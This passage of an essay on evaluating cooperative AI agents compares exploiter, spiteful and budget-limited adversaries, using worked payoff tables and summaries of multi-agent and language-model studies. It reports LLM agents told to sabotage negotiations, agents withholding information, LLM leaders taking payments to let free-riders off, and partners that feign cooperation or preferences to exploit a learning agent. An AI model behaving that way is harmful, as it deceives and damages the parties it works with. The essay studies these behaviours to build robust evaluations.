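Exploiters that keep learning seem to be useful in training too. *Learning to Contest* (2026) trained cooperative agents to resist free-riders, and measured the free-rider's advantage on an index that falls to about 1 when there is nothing left to take. The index was about 1.2 to 1.5 for agents trained against learning exploiters, and 1.8 to 2.2 for agents trained against a fixed free-rider. It was highest with a single free-rider and fell to about 1 with two or more, because the defectors left less cooperative surplus to take. A low score can therefore mean that the agents defended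 themselves well or that there was little left to take, and an evaluator would need the agents' own losses to tell which.

The main weakness of the exploiter test is that it misses harm that earns the partner nothing. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) told groups of language models to maximise the group's revenue. The agents needed information from one another, and sending it did not affect the sender's own payoff. Some of the eight models reached about 80% of the maximum and others stayed below 20%, partly because agents withheld information or sent it late. An exploiter would be indifferent between sending and withholding, so a test that breaks ties in the agent's favour would predict no loss, whether the agents acted out of rivalry or confusion. Breaking ties against the agent would catch this case, but not one in which withholding slightly reduced the partner's own payoff.

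### The case for a spiteful adversary

A true worst case covers every partner, whether it is greedy, vengeful, hacked or broken. If no supplier can push a buyer's payoff below −2, the evaluator doesn't need to know what kind of supplier the buyer faces, or whether that supplier profits outside the game, as Ford and Böhme's short-seller does.

However, the guarantee holds only if the evaluator has found the worst partner, and no search can ensure that for a language model. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* tested its agents against greedy and learning partners instead of proving a worst-case guarantee, which it calls "not straightforward to define in general-sum games". But the security payoff is well defined in any finite game, and it is harder to decide whether an agent should maximise it.

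In *Beyond Worst-Case Attacks*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024) study attackers that tamper with what an agent observes. They point out that defences built for the strongest attack often do poorly when the attack is weak or absent. They also give reasons to expect weak attacks: an attacker may first have to get past well-protected sensors, and even researchers find the optimal attack hard to learn.

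This trade-off can sometimes be avoided. *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game* (2023) trained agents to treat each teammate's loyalty as unknown, because an adversary could take over any member of the team. These teams resisted worst-case attacks better than the alternatives and still cooperated about as well as ordinary teams when nobody was hostile. But in tasks such as the paper's simulated battles, the loyal members could keep fighting without the traitor, whereas an agent with only one partner has no other teammate to rely on.

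### The case for a partner with limits

A sacrifice budget allows sabotage that hurts the partner only a little, which an exploiter test misses, but not sabotage so damaging to the partner that it can leave every agent with the same score. Lauffer and colleagues limit sabotage in another way, by requiring the adversary to be rational towards someone.

The limit is hard to justify. An evaluator might base it on what the partner can afford to lose, such as a deposit, or on what people in experiments have paid to harm others. If the threat is an intruder, the limit could be the share of the partner's decisions that the intruder can control, as in *Rethinking Adversarial Policies* by Liu and colleagues. Any of these limits can be wrong. The experiments used small stakes, and a partner with a large enough bet outside the game can lose its whole deposit and still profit.

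A small change in the budget can also reverse a ranking, as raising it from 1.2 to 1.6 did in one of the cooperative games above. An evaluator free to choose a single budget could therefore have determined the winner. Evaluators should instead report results for several budgets, which requires knowing the partner's payoffs.

### Deterrence and damage limits

Greedy and spiteful partners also require different defences. Retaliation deters only a partner that cares about its own payoff, so against a spiteful partner the agent has to limit how much it stands to lose.

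Suppose a buyer expects ten deliveries from one supplier. Good parts give payoffs of (6, 6), and shoddy parts, which are cheaper to make, give (3, 8). Sabotaged parts wreck the buyer's machine and give (−10, 5). The buyer can defend itself in several ways:

- **Suing** after every bad delivery costs the buyer 1 and the supplier 4.
- **Testing** every delivery costs the buyer 1 and saves the machine, so that sabotaged parts leave the buyer with −1.
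- **Leaving** after the first bad delivery means buying elsewhere, which gives the buyer 4 per delivery and the old supplier nothing.

The table shows the buyer's own loss over all ten deliveries, compared with ten good deliveries and no testing.

| Defence | Own loss under the exploiter | Own loss under the spiteful adversary |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 160 |
| Sue | 0 | 170 |
| Test | 40 | 70 |
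| Leave | 3 | 34 |
| Test and leave | 13 | 25 |

The threat of a lawsuit lowers the supplier's payoff from shoddy parts to 4, so a greedy supplier sends good ones. A saboteur ignores the threat, and the buyer pays legal fees on top of its other losses. Testing cuts the saboteur's damage by more than half but doesn't discourage shoddy parts. If the buyer has another supplier to turn to, leaving helps in both cases, because a greedy supplier wants to keep the customer until the last delivery and a saboteur gets only one chance.

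An evaluator who considered only an exploiter would recommend suing, which is the worst defence in the table against a saboteur. If the evaluator considered only a saboteur, they would recommend testing and leaving, but most of the buyer's loss against an exploiter would then be the cost of the tests.

*When Transparency Backfires* (2026) found a similar difference in groups of language-model agents whose leaders could punish members for contributing too little. Ordinary members contributed more after being punished, but an adversary that followed a fixed script did not, and the group lost more than the adversary's missing contribution. Punishment can't deter a partner that never adjusts, whether or not that partner is hostile. Greedy members could also escape punishment by paying the leaders. With GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, leaders were more lenient towards members who paid them, and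 members who had escaped punishment often kept paying and free-riding. This happened even when everyone could see the payments.

### The price of safety in Coins

An early experiment with learning agents shows how much cooperation an agent can lose by guarding only against harm. *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2018) used a game called Coins, in which two players, each assigned a colour, collect coins of both colours on a five-by-five board. A player gains 1 for any coin it picks up, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. The players' combined score is highest when each collects only its own colour.

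Lerer and Peysakhovich trained one policy to maximise the sum of both players' rewards, and it learned to leave the other player's coins alone. They trained another to maximise only its own reward, and it learned to grab every coin. Their agent, a version of tit-for-tat, switches between these two policies. Whenever its partner departs from the cooperative policy, the agent simulates the rest of the game to estimate how much the partner gained. Once these gains add up to more than a threshold, the agent plays the greedy policy for long enough that the partner loses more than it gained, then goes back to cooperating.

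They scored each strategy in three ways. Let S₁(X, Y) be the average payoff of a player using strategy X against a partner using Y, and let S₂(X, Y) be the partner's payoff. C is the strategy of always cooperating, and D is the strategy of always defecting.

- SelfMatch(X) = S₁(X, X), what the strategy earns when it plays itself.
- Safety(X) = S₁(X, D) − S₁(D, D), how the strategy does against a defector, compared with how a defector does.
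- IncentC(X) = S₂(X, C) − S₂(X, D), how much better off the partner is if it cooperates.

| Agent's strategy | SelfMatch | Safety | IncentC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 68 | −58 | −41 |
| Always defect | 2 | 0 | −58 |
| Tit-for-tat agent | 63 | −16 | 33 |

Safety measures the agent's own loss, and IncentC measures the partner's incentive. The defector ranks first on Safety alone, although it earns 2 with a copy of itself, compared with 68 for cooperators. A fourth strategy, which defects forever after any departure from the cooperative policy, scored almost the same as the defector (2, 0 and −59), because harmless differences in play triggered its defection.

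Lerer and Peysakhovich also published both players' payoffs for every pairing, which is enough to calculate the agent's own loss and the partner's gain. The table below uses mutual cooperation, (68, 68), as the reference outcome. Its last two columns assume that the partner either cooperates or defects, whichever gives it the higher payoff.

| Agent's strategy | L against a defector | L against the choosing partner | G for the choosing partner |
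|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 124 | 124 | 41 |
| Always defect | 66 | 66 | −66 |
| Tit-for-tat agent | 82 | −1 | −3 |

The defector loses least against a partner that always defects, but the tit-for-tat agent loses nothing against a partner that follows its own interest, because that partner earns 65 by cooperating and only 32 by defecting. Lerer and Peysakhovich found the same pattern in a stronger test, where they trained new partners from scratch to maximize the partners' own reward. These partners learned to cheat the cooperator but to cooperate with the tit-for-tat agent.

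Measuring every strategy's loss from the same reference outcome counts the defector's failure to achieve cooperation as a loss. If each strategy's loss were instead measured from its own SelfMatch score, the defector's loss would be zero, because it gets 2 whether it meets a copy of itself or any other defector.

None of these partners was spiteful. The defector had learned to maximise its own reward, so its results are a lower bound on the damage a spiteful partner could do. The tit-for-tat agent would also miss such damage, because it tracks its partner's gain, not its own loss. If the partner gives up 3 points to make the agent lose 10, the agent records a gain of −3. That lowers the running total, so harming the agent moves the partner further from punishment.

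### Language models told to be greedy or to sabotage

*Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2024) put greedy and sabotaging parties into the same negotiation. Six parties, all played by GPT-4, negotiated five issues in a construction project, with 720 possible deals. Each party had its own secret score for every deal and a minimum it would accept. After 24 rounds, the party proposing the project made a final offer. The offer succeeded if at least five parties got their minimum, including the proposer and the party funding the project.

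The researchers told greedy parties to maximise their own score while still aiming for a deal. They told the saboteur to prevent a deal or, if one seemed likely anyway, to get as much as it could for itself. The saboteur scored more from failure than from any possible deal, so it is closer to an exploiter that gains from failure than to a partner that accepts a loss to do harm. In some runs, the researchers also told it to try to lower a specific target's score.

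| Parties | Negotiations ending in a deal |
|---|---|
| All willing to compromise | 81% |
| One greedy party | 57% |
| Two greedy parties | 65% |
| Greedy proposer | 27% |
| All greedy | 26% |
| Saboteur with no set target | 63% |
| Saboteur with a set target | 58% |

By this measure, one greedy party did about as much damage as a saboteur. Abdelnabi and colleagues ran each experiment 20 times, so the gap between 57% and 63% is roughly one negotiation. The greedy party's role mattered much more. A greedy proposer cut the success rate to 27%, but no saboteur ever had that role. Comparing the saboteur's games with the 81% also slightly overstates the saboteur's damage, because a deal in those games had to satisfy all five other parties, while a deal in the ordinary game could fail to satisfy any one party except the proposer and the funder.

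The parties' scores separate the two roles better. Greedy parties and saboteurs both proposed deals that were good for themselves, but the greedy parties' deals were still fairly good for the group, while the saboteurs' deals were bad for it. The final deal sometimes gave greedy parties too much at others' expense. A saboteur with no set target opposed the majority so openly that the others often ignored it. When it had a target, it could side with the proposer and the funder, and the target got less in the final deal.

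García, Hájková and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness*, question whether the parties influence one another much. With GPT-4o mini, full negotiations succeeded in 80% of runs. A proposer working alone, with only the public description of the game, succeeded in 80% or 90%, depending on how many times it could revise its plan. The other parties vote automatically, so they can affect the result only by persuading the proposer.

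García and colleagues also measured inequality in the parties' payoffs with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone gets the same. Inequality was highest in the greedy games and much the same in the sabotaged games as in the ordinary ones. García and colleagues suggest that the saboteur had little effect on the proposer. But the Gini coefficient would miss some successful sabotage, because it stays the same when everyone's payoff falls by half. A better comparison would give the greedy party and the saboteur the same role in turn and report every party's payoff.

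### When a greedy partner pretends to be spiteful

*Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) shows how a partner can take advantage of an agent that works out what the partner wants and chooses its defence accordingly. In the paper's games, a defender divides guards among several targets, and an attacker who knows how likely each target is to be guarded chooses one to attack. The defender doesn't know how much the attacker values each target, so she tries different allocations and learns from the attacker's responses.

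In their example, one guard protects two targets, A and B. The defender loses 1 if an attack on either target succeeds. A successful attack is worth 3 to the attacker at A and 1 at B, and a failed attack is worth nothing. If the defender knows these payoffs, she guards A three quarters of the time and B one quarter, so attacking either target is worth 0.75 to the attacker on average. If he breaks ties in her favour, he attacks A, and she loses 0.25 on average.

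Suppose the attacker behaves as if A were also worth only 1 to him. His apparent gains then equal her losses, so the game looks zero-sum, and she guards each target half the time. He attacks A and averages 1.5, while her average loss rises to 0.5, so both his payoff and her loss double. As long as he keeps acting this way, she can't tell him from an attacker who really has those preferences.

Gan and colleagues prove that in every game of this kind, one of the attacker's best lies leads the defender to play her maximin policy, which she could have worked out without learning anything about him. If that policy protects every target some of the time and none of them all of the time, an attacker who wants only his own gain can get her to play it by pretending that the game is zero-sum, and so that he wants only to harm her.

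The defender can reduce the damage by deciding in advance how she will react to whatever she learns. Suppose that when the game looks zero-sum, she guards A half the time but B only 49% of the time. An attacker who wants to keep up the pretence must now attack B, which earns him 0.51, less than the 0.75 he would get by being honest. But if he pretended instead that A was worth 1.1 and she responded in the usual way, he would still average about 1.43. Gan and colleagues therefore plan her reactions to all the possible attackers together. If the list of possible attackers is finite, an efficient algorithm finds the best plan, under which no attacker gains by lying. For Stackelberg games in general, finding the best plan is NP-hard.

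The researchers also explain why the worst case is a poor way to compare such plans. No plan can earn more than the maximin value against an attacker who really is zero-sum, and a defender who believes everything she learns already earns that much, so a worst-case comparison would count her credulity as harmless. They instead divide what she gets by what she would have got if the same attacker had been honest, and take the lowest ratio across the possible attackers. In randomly generated games, credulity usually reduced her payoff very little. The loss was large once the researchers added a zero-sum attacker to the list of possibilities, because the other attackers could then imitate it.

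An agent that only learns which of its policies works best can have a similar problem. In *Beyond Worst-Case Attacks*, Liu and colleagues propose that an agent keep a set of policies and shift towards those that have earned the most. They judge the agent by its regret, which is how much more the best single policy in the set would have earned against the same attacks. The average regret per episode is at most 2H√(K ln K / T), where K is the number of policies, T is the number of episodes and H is the most the agent can earn in an episode. For five policies and 1,000 episodes, this bound is about 18% of H.

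This calculation treats the attacks as fixed, which is a mistake when the agent's policy keeps its partner honest. Suppose a buyer chooses between inspecting 51% of deliveries and never inspecting. As long as the supplier is honest, inspections only cost money, so the buyer learns to inspect less. Once it inspects fewer than half of the deliveries, a greedy supplier switches to fakes. Inspecting fakes costs money too, so the buyer has no reason to inspect more. It ends up with its maximin payoff of 0, though its regret may still be low.

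A partner can also hide its aims at first. *The Subtle Art of Defection* (2025) simulates language-model agents that cooperate to build credibility and then gradually defect. Even useful information about partners may not help an agent that bargains badly. In five-party negotiations that included hard bargainers, *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026) gave agents scores for how far to trust the others. The scores could improve results only if the agents held to their own minimum terms and weren't already doing about as well as they could.

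Adapting to partners may still be worthwhile, but evaluators should treat the learning rule as part of the agent's policy. They can then train an exploiter against the agent as it learns, in episodes long enough for the exploiter to build a false reputation and profit from it.

### What to report

Evaluators don't have to settle on one partner. A useful report would give the following results, all measured from the same reference outcome:

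- the partner's gain and the agent's own loss under an exploiter, with ties broken against the agent
- the agent's own loss under a spiteful adversary
- the agent's payoff as the partner's sacrifice budget, δ, rises.

For the buyer's three original policies, with the fair deal as the reference outcome, the report would look like this:

| | G, exploiter | L, exploiter | L, spiteful | Payoff at δ = 1 | Payoff at δ = 3.5 | Payoff at δ = 5 | Payoff at δ = 10 |
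|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Policy 2 | 1 | 1 | 11 | 5 | 5 | −3 | −5 |
| Policy 3 | 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −4 |

Both own losses are the reference payoff of 6 minus the payoffs at the two ends of the δ range. The columns in between show that policy 2 is the best choice unless the supplier will give up more than 4 to harm the buyer. A buyer who can't rule that out should prefer policy 1.

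If an agent will deal with ordinary businesses, its own loss against an exploiter is the best guide to what it stands to lose. The partner's gain shows how attractive a target the agent is, which matters when partners can choose among many agents. That gain shouldn't serve as a measure of safety, because it would rank policy 3 first.

An agent's own loss against a spiteful adversary matters most when anyone can join anonymously, when people can bet on the system's failure, or when a single disaster would be unacceptable. An owner can also use this loss to decide how much money or access to give the agent. Evaluators should report how much of the loss no policy could have avoided, which is 8 for the buyer.

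The δ results are most useful when the evaluator has some idea of how much the partner can bear to lose. If a supplier has posted a deposit of 3.5 and nothing else is at stake for it, the buyer can look up its own payoff at that budget. If the supplier could also profit elsewhere from the failure, the buyer should add that profit to the budget.

For agents too complex to analyse exactly, each of these numbers depends on how well the evaluator searched for partners. The report should therefore say how the evaluator trained each partner, for how long, and how much the results varied between runs. If a search for an exploiter found nothing, the report should also say how many attempts the evaluator made.
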